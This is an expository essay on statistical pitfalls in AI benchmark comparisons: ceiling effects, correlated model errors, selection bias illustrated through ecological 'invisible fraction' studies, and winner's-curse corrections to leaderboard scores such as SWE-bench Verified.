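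The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top five models score between 75 and 80 per cent on a 500-question test. Treating it as 22 questions gives an index of 0.85, but using all 500 gives 0.03. When they used the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

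The most direct check for a ceiling is to give the same models harder questions. If none are available, how models solve easy questions may still reveal differences in skill. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a test of this idea using questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge compared newer models' answers in pairs, using only correct answers. For 16 newer models, predictions based on the judge's verdicts had less than a fifth of the squared error of assuming that each was as good as the average earlier model. But the method did badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, so it may fail when a new kind of model appears.

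### When models make the same mistakes

Selecting models by total score favours those with more right answers, but there is no obvious reason it would favour models that give the same wrong answers. Shared mistakes are therefore better evidence of real convergence than similar scores are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for pairs from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend among 130 models, where each model was compared only with models of similar performance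 from other developers.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models built in completely different ways would often agree. Mistakes in the answer key also increase agreement. As models improve, a growing share of their "errors" may be correct answers that the key marks as wrong, and good models will agree on those. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how independent models would be expected to behave, and on which models and questions are compared.

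Some evidence of convergence comes from comparing models' outputs without an answer key. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that models and human readers picked out in 120 web documents. With the overlap expected by chance subtracted, agreement between two models was 0.056 for models from 2024 and 0.178 for models from 2026, while agreement between two readers was about 0.04. Models' answers to open-ended prompts have also become more similar over three years, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026). These trends suggest real convergence among released models, but not necessarily among all the variants developers train. If developers increasingly choose variants by the same criteria, released models will become more alike even if the full set of variants does not.

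Models with close scores can still answer many questions differently. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models scoring above 60 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the questions. If two models each got 70 per cent right and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on at least 42 per cent, so the models in the study were probably more alike than that.

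### A correlation that changes sign

Correlations between benchmarks can also point to selection, because selecting models on a total score can turn a positive correlation negative. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found such a reversal on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5. Among 188 mostly better-known models, the correlation was −0.64.

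However, Sha and Zhao took all 188 models with public scores on the benchmarks' subtasks rather than choosing them by score, and this group happened to over-represent well-known models. A score cut would also have to be extremely strict to produce a correlation of −0.64. If scores are normal and correlate at 0.5 in the pool, keeping the top 188 by their total on the two tests gives about −0.44. Reaching −0.64 would mean keeping only about eight models.

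Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, so the scores correlate positively in a pool of mixed sizes, but this effect largely disappears among models of similar size. Statistically controlling for size estimates the correlation that would remain if all the models were the same size.

| Models | Correlation | After controlling for size |
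|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | +0.50 | +0.32 |
| Subset of 188 | −0.64 | −0.63 |

Controlling for model size closes only about a sixth of the gap between the two groups. (For the full leaderboard, the control covers the 3,502 models whose size Sha and Zhao could determine.) They also checked seven subpopulations of the leaderboard, some defined by size, and the correlation was positive in every one. But among the subset's 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68. Size therefore seems to explain less than they suggest.

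The cause of the reversal is not settled. Sha and Zhao mention further selection effects and differences in training style as possible reasons the negative correlation remains after the control. Developers may have tuned some well-known models for mathematics in ways that weakened their other reasoning, or models may have become well known because they were unusually good at one thing. The subtask scores may also differ from the leaderboard's main scores. Collecting subtask scores for a random sample of the other models, with the same mix of sizes, would help distinguish these explanations.

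### Counting the ways in which models differ

Sha and Zhao use *effective dimensionality* (ED) to estimate how many independent differences between models a set of benchmarks measures. They subtract each benchmark's average score and then use principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in which the models differ. If λ is the variance along each direction,

ED = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

ED is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it is split equally among six. Across all the models, ED for the leaderboard's six benchmarks is only about 1.7, so close scores on all six are much weaker evidence of similarity than six independent results would be.

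Sha and Zhao sorted the models by overall score and calculated ED for overlapping groups of 500. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

A ceiling effect could cause such a fall. Two uncorrelated benchmarks with equal variance have an ED of 2. If one becomes so easy that its variance drops to a tenth, the other accounts for nearly all the variation and ED falls to 1.2, although the benchmarks are still uncorrelated. Sha and Zhao therefore rescaled every benchmark to the same variance within each group, which would restore the ED to 2 in this example. On the leaderboard, rescaling made the decline more consistent. A trend statistic went from −0.42 to −0.72, where −1 would mean that every later group had a lower ED than every earlier one.

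After rescaling, ED depends only on the correlations. For K benchmarks it equals

K/(1 + (K − 1)q),

where q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. The decline must therefore come from stronger correlations. Scores near a ceiling consist mostly of noise, which tends to weaken correlations and raise ED, so a simple ceiling effect cannot explain the fall. It might explain part of the recovery among the strongest models. Sha and Zhao think the recovery probably reflects more varied approaches to training. These are the strongest models on a leaderboard of openly available ones, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

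The stronger correlations still don't prove convergence. Rescaling the scores removes information about how far apart they are, so a low ED shows only that models differ in fewer independent ways. Sha and Zhao conclude that scores became more positively correlated, but ED alone can't distinguish positive correlations from negative ones because squaring the correlations removes their sign.

Sorting models by overall score can also change the correlations between benchmarks, much as a cutoff on total score does. If two benchmarks are unrelated across the whole pool, ED would fall from 2 towards 1 among models with almost the same total. With six positively correlated benchmarks, sorting could also raise ED, so the direction of any error is unclear. Sorting by a test outside the six would reduce this problem.

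### Tasks that became too easy

A ceiling effect does seem to explain much of a similar decline on SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent either passes or fails each task, so if a share p of agents solve a task, the variance of scores on that task is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half the agents succeed, but less than 0.05 when 95 per cent do.

Sha and Zhao studied 134 agents and found that ED fell by 28 per cent as the average solve rate rose from 25 to 66 per cent. They also report a 17 per cent fall between an early group of agents and a late one, whose average solve rates were 40 and 64 per cent. They found no downward trend when they repeated the trend analysis on 70 of the 500 tasks, chosen because their variance had changed by less than 20 per cent between the two groups.

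The 70 tasks may not represent the rest. Their ED ranged from 13.6 to 18.2, compared with 7.9 for all 500 tasks, so agents had unusually varied patterns of success and failure on them. Sha and Zhao reasonably describe the original decline as only partly an artifact.

### Scores that developers leave out

These analyses use tables that give most models' scores on the same tests. Developers' announcements are much harder to compare. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared for only one model. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. The counts exclude model cards, the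 technical documents released with many models, so developers may have published more comparable scores there.

A developer that highlights only its competitive results is selecting each score separately, based on how well the model did on that benchmark. In a table assembled from announcements, the models will then look closer together on each benchmark than if every developer had reported every result.

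Developers may also leave out a score for other reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no result for MMLU or for MATH-500, another mathematics test. The developers may have dropped these tests because they are saturated, or because of cost or marketing. Whatever the reason, a table of reported MMLU scores omits some of the strongest models.

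These gaps also make correlations unreliable. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses scores collected from papers and model cards, covering 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but the collection is only 33.8 per cent complete. If the gaps were random, a typical pair of benchmarks would share about nine models. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so even its sign is uncertain.

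### Five checks, in order

An analyst can check the possible causes in the following order, recording how much the spread or correlation changes at each step. The pool of models comes first because the later comparisons depend on which models are in it.

1. **Widen the pool.** Add less well-known models and, if the developer will share them, dropped variants. If the scores spread out or a correlation changes sign, the original group was not representative. This doesn't show why, as the MATH and MuSR results illustrate.
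2. **Control for size.** Compare models with similar numbers of parameters. If an unusual correlation disappears, differences in size probably caused it. Many commercial developers keep these numbers secret, so this check works best on open models.
3. **Use harder items.** If the same models now score further apart, the first test was too easy. If they stay close and also make the same mistakes, shared methods become more likely. Selection remains possible, because it also narrows scores on correlated tests.
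4. **Add older models.** If the test separates old models from new ones but not new ones from each other, it can still detect large differences in skill. Older models can also restore variety. When Sha and Zhao added one randomly chosen early agent to the late SWE-bench group, ED rose in 86 per cent of trials.
5. **Retest on new questions.** If the scores fall and spread out, developers had probably selected partly on luck. If the order changes but the spread does not, the original differences may have been mostly noise, which is common: *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* finds no statistical support for 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, even before allowing for selection. A stable result does not rule out selection, because a developer may have dropped variants that really were worse.

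## How population ecologists study traits when only survivors can be measured

Population ecologists often cannot measure a trait in every animal or plant they study, because some die before the trait appears. For example, flower size cannot be measured in a plant that dies as a seedling. If the dead would have differed from the survivors, measuring only adults gives the wrong average and spread.

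Biologists use the term *viability selection* for differences in survival that depend on an individual's traits. In 1988 Alan Grafen introduced the term *invisible fraction* for individuals that die before showing the trait of interest. Mittell and Morrissey (2024), in *The missing fraction problem as an episodes of selection problem*, give two conditions under which these deaths cause bias. Selection must act early in life, and the traits it acts on must be correlated with the trait measured later. This is incidental selection, except that the measured trait does not yet exist when selection happens.

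### Plants that die before they flower

Several studies of the yellow monkeyflower, a North American wildflower, had found that plants with larger flowers make more seeds. Flowers should therefore get larger over the generations, yet wild populations keep a wide range of flower sizes. *What Constrains Directional Selection on Complex Traits in the Wild?* (Mojica, 2011) describes an experiment, first published by Mojica and John Kelly in 2010, that helps explain why.

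Nine generations of selective breeding had produced one line with small flowers and one with large flowers, alongside a control line. Over three summers Mojica planted 1,875 seedlings from these lines on a mountain site in Oregon. The line showed roughly how large a seedling's flowers would be, even if it died before flowering. These are the results for all three years together:

| Line | Typical flower width | Seedlings planted | Share that flowered | Seeds per flowering plant | Seeds per seedling planted |
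|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 mm | 678 | 63% | 19 | 11.6 |
| Control | 13 mm | 566 | 30% | 33 | 9.8 |
| Large | 18 mm | 631 | 5% | 51 | 2.5 |

Someone who studied only the flowering plants would conclude that selection favours large flowers. Including the plants that died young reverses that conclusion. Weis (2017), in *Detecting the “invisible fraction” bias in resurrection experiments*, puts the large-flowered line's advantage among survivors at about twofold, but this is less certain than the table suggests because most of the seeds came from one good year. He also writes that juvenile mortality was ten times greater in the large-flowered line, but the death rates were about 95 per cent in that line and 37 per cent in the other, so survival, rather than mortality, differed by a factor of about 12.

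The plants died because they were slow to flower, not because their flowers were large. The small-flowered line took 45 days on average to flower and the large-flowered line took 69, and many of the slower plants ran out of water before flowering. Slow starters such as run G in the successive-halving example fail in a similar way.

Small flowers did not have the advantage every year, since in 2009 the control line made the most seeds per seedling. Mojica did not count the seeds each plant fathered through its pollen, and plants with larger flowers might father more.

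The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the deaths narrowed the spread, if we assume that the plants that died would have had the same average flower size and variation as the survivors of their own line. On the scale Mojica uses, the square root of the width in millimetres, the variance would then be 0.49 among all the seedlings and 0.27 among those that flowered. The deaths would have removed a little under half of the variance, whereas a strict cutoff on flower size that kept the same proportion, a third, of a normally distributed population would have removed 72 per cent. The loss would probably be smaller in a wild population, because this experiment began with lines that breeders had deliberately made different.

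Selection can also remove one source of variation while another keeps the total spread wide. Quéméré, Gaillard and colleagues (2018), in *Between-population differences in the genetic and maternal components of body mass*, compared young roe deer in a poor French habitat and a richer Swedish one. The variance in winter body mass was similar, at 6.7 kg² in France and 6.0 kg² in Sweden, but inherited differences accounted for about 5 per cent of it in France and 44 per cent in Sweden. Early deaths may have removed much of the inherited variation in the French herd, while differences between good and bad birth years added non-inherited variation. The herds' histories might also explain the contrast, and the researchers did not compare the same deer before and after the deaths.

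### How large the bias can be

Weis studied the problem in *resurrection experiments*, in which biologists grow old stored seeds beside fresh ones from the same place to see how a population has evolved. Project Baseline has frozen seeds from 61 North American plant species for such experiments. If some seeds die in storage, the plants that grow from the rest may not represent their generation.

Let G be the genetic covariance between a seed trait that affects survival and a trait of the adult plant, such as flowering date. Let β be the *selection gradient*, which measures how strongly survival depends on the seed trait. The average of the adult trait is then wrong by

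bias = G × β.

Weis gives both traits a variance of 1, so G is a correlation and the bias is measured in standard deviations. If every seed below some value dies and every seed above it lives, β equals i, the rise in the mean calculated earlier for a strict cut.

| Seeds that die | What decides which die | β | Bias if G = 0.25 | Bias if G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Seed trait alone | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
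| 50% | Seed trait alone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | Mostly other causes | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 95% | Seed trait alone | 2.06 | 0.52 | 2.06 |

In the worst case, the error is about two standard deviations. In the mildest case, with 5 per cent dead and a correlation of 0.25, the bias is negligible, whether it is the 0.01 or so that Weis reports or the 0.03 that his formula gives.

The bias depends on both the death rate and how strongly the seed trait affects which seeds die. Half the seeds die in both middle rows, but the bias is 16 times larger in the row where the trait alone determines which ones die. The bias is always small when few seeds die, but it can be small or large when many do.

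If the old and the fresh seeds lose the same kinds of individuals in the same proportions, both averages are wrong by the same amount, so the difference between them is still correct even when the bias is large. Equal death rates do not guarantee this, since different kinds of seed may have died in each group. A correction worked out for one year also might not suit the next, because selection can change. McAdam and Boutin's *Variation in Viability Selection Among Cohorts of Juvenile Red Squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)* reports that selection on the growth of young squirrels varied among 13 yearly cohorts.

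### Learning about the dead from their relatives

Biologists can't record a flowering date for a seed that dies, but its siblings may survive to flower. They can therefore compare each family's survival rate with the average trait value of its survivors. If families that flower late also lose more seeds, the survivors probably flower earlier than the full group would have. Weis takes this approach from Jarrod Hadfield, who in 2008 described the invisible fraction as a missing-data problem.

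To test the comparison, Weis simulated 200 families of 20 seeds each and let half the seeds die. When the correlation between survival and the adult trait was below 0.2, the bias was usually no more than 0.1 standard deviations. Moderate or strong correlations reliably indicated a serious bias, but did not by themselves show the correct average.

Wadgymar, Daws and Anderson (2017), in *Integrating viability and fecundity selection to illuminate the adaptive nature*, planted 4,510 seedlings from 24 families of a mountain plant in the field in Colorado. They averaged each family's flowering date over the plants that flowered, but averaged its reproductive success over all its plants, including those that died. Selection before flowering favoured late-flowering families, while selection among the flowering plants favoured early ones. A study of the flowering plants alone would have found only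 the selection for early flowering.

The family averages still come from survivors. If the latest-flowering members of every family die first, each average is too early, and comparing families does not reveal the error. For this reason, Wadgymar and colleagues think their estimates are probably too cautious. According to Mojica, Hadfield questions whether any method without experimental manipulation can measure selection accurately when individuals die before showing the trait.

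Ecologists can also model the trait and survival together, much as the Heckman technique models benchmark scores together with the decision to report them. Weis describes a version that links the trait to survival through the genes relatives share. Ingelin Steinsland and colleagues used it on barn owls and found that selection on the genes for females' spot size begins in the nest, before the spots have fully formed.

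Measuring relatives can also reveal an effect that the individuals' own measurements hide. Among adult Soay sheep, larger size appears to be an advantage, yet their body size has not increased as much over the generations as that advantage predicts. In *Unmeasured prior viability selection resolves the paradox of stasis for body size*, Mittell and colleagues (2025) found that large lambs survive their first year better, but that lambs with genes for large adult size are more likely to die. Using the lambs' own size to estimate selection on adult size would have given the wrong direction. Nobody yet knows which early trait causes the deaths.

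When biologists know the early trait, they can measure it in every newborn and work out how selection on it changes later traits. Mittell and Morrissey recommend this where the data exist, and family comparisons where they do not. Some traits can be measured from birth, which avoids the problem. Chen, Soulsbury and colleagues (2025), in *Early-life viability selection targets deleterious mutations in exons*, predicted harmful mutations in male black grouse at three ages and found that selection against them acted mainly between the chick and yearling stages. They could not have learned when the selection happened from adults alone.

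### Averages that rise while individuals decline

Deaths continue to change a population after the trait has appeared. Suppose 100 female birds lay seven eggs each in their first year and another 100 lay five, and every bird lays 0.2 fewer eggs each year. If 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second survive each year, the average clutch rises from 6.0 eggs to 6.13 and then to 6.2. The average rises even though every bird's clutch shrinks, because the birds that lay fewer eggs tend to die sooner. Biologists call this *selective disappearance*.

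Measuring the same individuals repeatedly can separate the two effects. In a method that Martijn van de Pol and Simon Verhulst published in 2006, biologists fit an equation of the form

trait = a + b × age + c × age at last record,

with an extra term for lasting differences between individuals. The coefficient b estimates how a bird changes as it gets older, and c estimates how longer-lived birds differ from shorter-lived ones of the same age.

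Fay, Ravussin and colleagues (2021), in *Age-specific reproduction in female pied flycatchers*, used this method on two Swiss populations of a small migratory bird, with records going back to the 1980s. The average clutch size of all females alive at each age rose until the oldest age group, six or older. Within individual females, clutch size peaked at age three and then fell by about 0.23 eggs. Across the traits that changed with age, the population averages understated the late-life decline by 44 to 100 per cent.

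Only nest success, the chance that a clutch produces at least one chick old enough to ring, showed clear evidence that poor performers disappeared. The estimate for clutch size was in the same direction, but its 95 per cent interval included zero. The result for nest success may be overstated, because some females whose nests failed may have moved elsewhere rather than died. The steep fall in nest success late in life also depends heavily on the oldest group, which contained few birds.

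The method assumes that long-lived and short-lived individuals change at the same rate. In *A comparison of methods to assess selective disappearance and quantify ageing*, Sanghvi, Ivimey-Cook and colleagues (2026) simulated 27 situations and found that the usual equation gave biased results when birds that died early also aged faster or slower than the others. Comparing only individuals measured at two successive ages also gave biased estimates, which were up to 40 per cent off late in life. Letting the effect of age depend on the age at which an individual was last recorded kept the error to about 10 per cent or less when every living individual was measured.

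### Applying the methods to AI models

None of these biologists discusses AI, so the comparison here is an analogy. Candidates correspond to juveniles, and variants trained from the same base model correspond to a family, here called a *lineage*. Age can correspond to either training time or a developer's successive releases.

Suppose a developer trained 20 variants in each of four lineages, kept some based on their coding performance, and has mathematics scores only for the ones it kept.

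| Lineage | Variants trained | Variants kept | Average mathematics score of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 56 |
| D | 20 | 4 | 52 |

The 40 survivors average 60. Lineages that lost more variants also have lower scores, which is the warning sign Weis looks for. Giving each lineage equal weight, because each began with 20 variants, lowers the average to 58. Even that is probably too high, since the dropped variants in a lineage may well have been worse at mathematics than the ones the developer kept. A lineage with no survivors would be missing from the table.

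Four lineages are also far too few for a reliable test. A correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, while about 0.14 is enough with the 200 families in Weis's simulation. Outsiders face a larger obstacle, because they seldom know how many variants of each lineage a developer trained.

Selective disappearance has a close counterpart in training. In the successive-halving example, the four surviving runs gained 23 points, from an average measured score of 42 after 1,000 steps to 65 at the end. All eight runs averaged 37.6 after 1,000 steps, so comparing that average with the survivors' final one gives a gain of 27.4 points. The extra 4.4 points came from stopping the weaker runs.

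If all eight runs had finished, they would have gained 26.9 points on average, mainly because of E and G, so 23 points is not the typical gain for this developer's training either. Sanghvi and colleagues found this problem with comparing the same individuals at successive ages. Such comparisons measure how survivors change, and the others might have changed at a different rate.

Successive releases fit the analogy less well. If developers with weak models stop publishing scores, the average score of new models can rise even when no developer has improved. Following the same developers over time removes this effect. But each new release is a different model, chosen from a new pool of candidates, so a developer's scores can rise because of better training or stricter selection. As with the old and fresh seeds, comparing two releases is safe if selection biased both equally, but testing three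 variants one year and 27 the next biases them unequally.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Ecologists can't measure the flowers of a plant that died as a seedling, but a developer can store a discarded model's weights and test them years later, even on benchmarks that did not exist when it dropped the model. It can also resume a stopped run if it saved the checkpoint and the training settings. The developer could then measure the missing candidates instead of inferring their scores. But if it deletes the candidates it thought least promising, the archive will still have an invisible fraction that can't be measured.

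People also design the gates that AI models must pass, so a developer may have a written rule and the score of every candidate it rejected. Mittell and colleagues, by contrast, could not identify the early trait behind the lambs' deaths. A developer with those records can use the more direct of the two strategies that Mittell and Morrissey describe, treating the gate score as the known early trait. Outsiders without the records are closer to the sheep researchers' position, as are developers whose staff don't write down why they reject models.

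This deliberate design can make the bias larger than it usually is in nature. Weis treats a strict cut on a trait perfectly correlated with the one of interest as an extreme case. A developer comes close to it by applying a pass mark to a coding benchmark and then publishing the results of the same test. If the developer keeps the top 5 per cent of a normally distributed pool, the published average is about two standard deviations above the pool's. Most seeds may die of causes unrelated to the trait, which dilutes the bias, but AI candidates need not be lost in this way. Noise in the score used for the cut does, however, weaken the effect on true ability.

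Inference from relatives transfers least well to AI models because it depends on knowing how closely relatives should resemble one another. Half-siblings share about a quarter of their genes through their common parent, which geneticists can build into their models. No such figure exists for two variants of the same base model. One may have had a little extra training and the other so much that it resembles a different lineage more closely. Lineages also mix when developers train on text from other models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A developer could measure the resemblance by testing a random sample of variants from each lineage, but the sample would have to include variants the developer had dropped.

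## Correcting the score of a system chosen for scoring well

The top score on a leaderboard is public, unlike the scores of dropped variants, but it is probably too high because of the winner's curse. Each model's score is unbiased on its own, but a model is more likely to come first when chance has raised its score.

For two models with normally distributed noise, the winner's score is too high on average by

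s φ(Δ/s),

where Δ is the real difference in ability, s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between their scores, and φ is the height of the bell curve. Xu and colleagues simulated two models that really solve 50 and 50.5 per cent of tasks. On a test of 500 tasks, s is about 3.2 points and the formula gives an inflation of 1.2 points. The weaker model won 43 per cent of the time. When the stronger model's ability was 60 per cent instead, it nearly always won on merit, and the inflation was less than 0.01 points. On a test of only 50 tasks, the same two pairs would have inflations of 4.0 and 2.4 points.

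More data helps less when the competing systems are closer in performance. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that however large the sample, two options can be so nearly equal that ignoring selection still gives unreliable results.

### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by running the contest again many times on a computer. They treat the published scores as if they were the models' true abilities, then create new leaderboards from the benchmark's own tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 tasks and 173 entries, the procedure is:

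1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once. Each task brings every model's result with it, which preserves the tendency of models to fail on the same tasks.
2. Score all 173 models on the drawn tasks and rank them.
3. Take the model that comes first and subtract its original score, on all 500 tasks, from its score in the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
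5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The correction for first place was 1.12 points, so the winners of the draws must have exceeded their original scores by about 1.5 points on average. Because two models shared first place, Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place, which gave 0.90 points for each leader.

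Statisticians call this kind of resampling a *bootstrap*. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has (N), but this one draws a smaller number, m, which here is N^0.9 rounded down.

The ordinary version underestimates luck when models are nearly tied. Suppose all the models are equally good. Their published scores still differ by chance, but the bootstrap treats those differences as real. A model that was lucky the first time starts every draw with an advantage and needs less fresh luck to win, and only fresh luck counts towards the correction. Drawing fewer tasks makes the fresh luck larger compared with the old. If the noise is normal, the method recovers on average a share

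1/√(1 + m/N)

of the true inflation. (The winner's combined luck is √(1 + m/N) times what fresh noise alone would produce, and a share 1/(1 + m/N) of it is fresh.) That is 71 per cent for the ordinary bootstrap, 81 per cent when drawing 268 tasks out of 500, and 96 per cent when drawing 41. In the simulated near-tie, Xu and colleagues removed 82 per cent of the inflation with 268 tasks and 96 per cent with 41, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

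The paper also proves that the leftover bias becomes negligible compared with the original bias as the benchmark grows, but the proof requires m/N to approach zero, which happens very slowly with the default m. Even with a million tasks, the method would draw a quarter of them and recover 89 per cent of the original bias.

Drawing far fewer tasks hides real differences between models. When one simulated model was ten points better than the other, almost no correction was necessary, but the method subtracted 0.82 points with 41 tasks, compared with 0.18 with 268. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the default worked best unless many models were almost exactly tied, but on all 14 benchmarks they examined, it gave the smallest correction of the six settings they compared. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place ranged from 1.12 to 1.91 points, so 0.90 is a cautious estimate.

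### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

The snapshot dates from 27 February 2026. The correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. They came first in 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the draws. The third-placed model, with a published score of 78.8 per cent, came first in 26.4 per cent.

Xu and colleagues publish the corrected scores with rank intervals and tiers in a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). A model's *rank interval* is the range of places it takes in the draws, leaving out up to a tenth of the results at each end. To form the top tier, they go down the leaderboard and add models as long as all the intervals share at least one place. The first two models' intervals run from 1st to 6th, the third's from 1st to 7th, and the fourth's from 2nd to 13th, so all four share places 2 to 6. The full tier has thirteen models, whose intervals all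 include 6th place.

The 13 models may not be equally good, since a tier only groups models that the benchmark can't reliably rank. The tier's size depends on the analyst's choices. Widening the intervals from 80 to 99 per cent of the draws expands it to 29 models. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 software projects, and when Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from one project vary together, the tier shrank to four models. The correction for first place hardly changed.

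RULER's intervals describe each model separately and do not guarantee that all of them are right at once. To get ranges of places with that guarantee, an analyst can compare every pair of models, using a threshold strict enough to allow for the number of comparisons. If two models clearly beat a given model, its best possible place is third. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives ranges in this way. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) includes two ways to set the threshold: Holm's correction for multiple tests and a bootstrap of the largest difference between any two models. With 173 models there are 29,756 one-sided comparisons, so the threshold must be strict and the ranges can be wide.

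During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Increases this small don't show by themselves that the new leader was better. They may still reflect real improvements, because the 0.9-point estimate is for the February 2026 leaderboard, and each 2025 record had to beat a previous record that was probably inflated too.

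Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. These are six of the 14:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
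| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are for tests of 50 tasks. But the corrections for Telecom, which had a clear leader, and Retail, which did not, differ by a factor of 12, even though both customer service tests have the same number of tasks and models.

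The February ranking is out of date. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0 per cent on 1 September, and the top seven models were within two points of each other. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the benchmark is saturated. Vals AI gives every model the same simple agent program, whereas the February entries used many different ones, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. The size of the February correction doesn't apply to the newer scores either, because the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points at 79 per cent but only 0.8 at 97 per cent.

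### Checking the correction

Xu and colleagues tested their method in two ways. They first split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, used one half to rank the models and calculate the correction, and checked the result against the winner's score on the other half. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. (Inflation is larger here than on the full benchmarks because each ranking uses half the tasks.)

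The correction made the error larger on two benchmarks, Tau2 Telecom and a pooled version of LiveBench. Both had clear leaders and little inflation to remove. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, where each half had only 25 tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before the correction and still 3.2 points too high after it.

The split halves don't reveal the models' true abilities, so Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they set the abilities themselves. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 after it. They ran three other corrections on the same data:

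| Correction | Average error of winner's score | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |

The last column is the root mean squared error, which counts random errors as well as systematic ones. It falls much less than the average error does. A particular winner's corrected score can still easily be a point and a half off, because the correction subtracts the average amount of luck, and that model may have had more or less.

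### Splitting the tasks

The simplest way to avoid the inflation is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and publish its score on another. This needs no assumption about how abilities are distributed. But each step then uses fewer tasks, which makes the choice worse and the published score noisier. In simulations based on a US job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the best site with half the data lowered the average benefit of the chosen site by about a quarter.

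The version in the table keeps the ranking based on all the tasks. It measures how much the winner's score drops from one half of the tasks to the other and averages the drop over 200 splits. This is similar to the matched-half test in which same-item optimism was found among checkpoints. The average drop is then multiplied by √½, since inflation on the full benchmark should be smaller by about that factor. This removed almost all the average inflation, but the correction varied more across simulated benchmarks than it did with resampling.

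### Shrinking scores towards the average

*Empirical Bayes* methods pull every score towards the average of the group, by an amount that depends on how noisy the test is and how much the models differ. The earlier formula for expected ability, 60 + 0.8(s − 60), does this.

For tests that a model passes or fails task by task, statisticians often assume that abilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose the abilities on a leaderboard have an average of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of about 11 points. With a beta distribution, this is equivalent to having already seen each model solve 12 out of 20 tasks. A leader that solves 396 of 500 tasks (79.2 per cent) then has an estimated ability of

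(396 + 12)/(500 + 20) = 78.5 per cent.

If it had instead solved 40 out of 50, the estimate would fall from 80 to 52/70, or 74.3 per cent.

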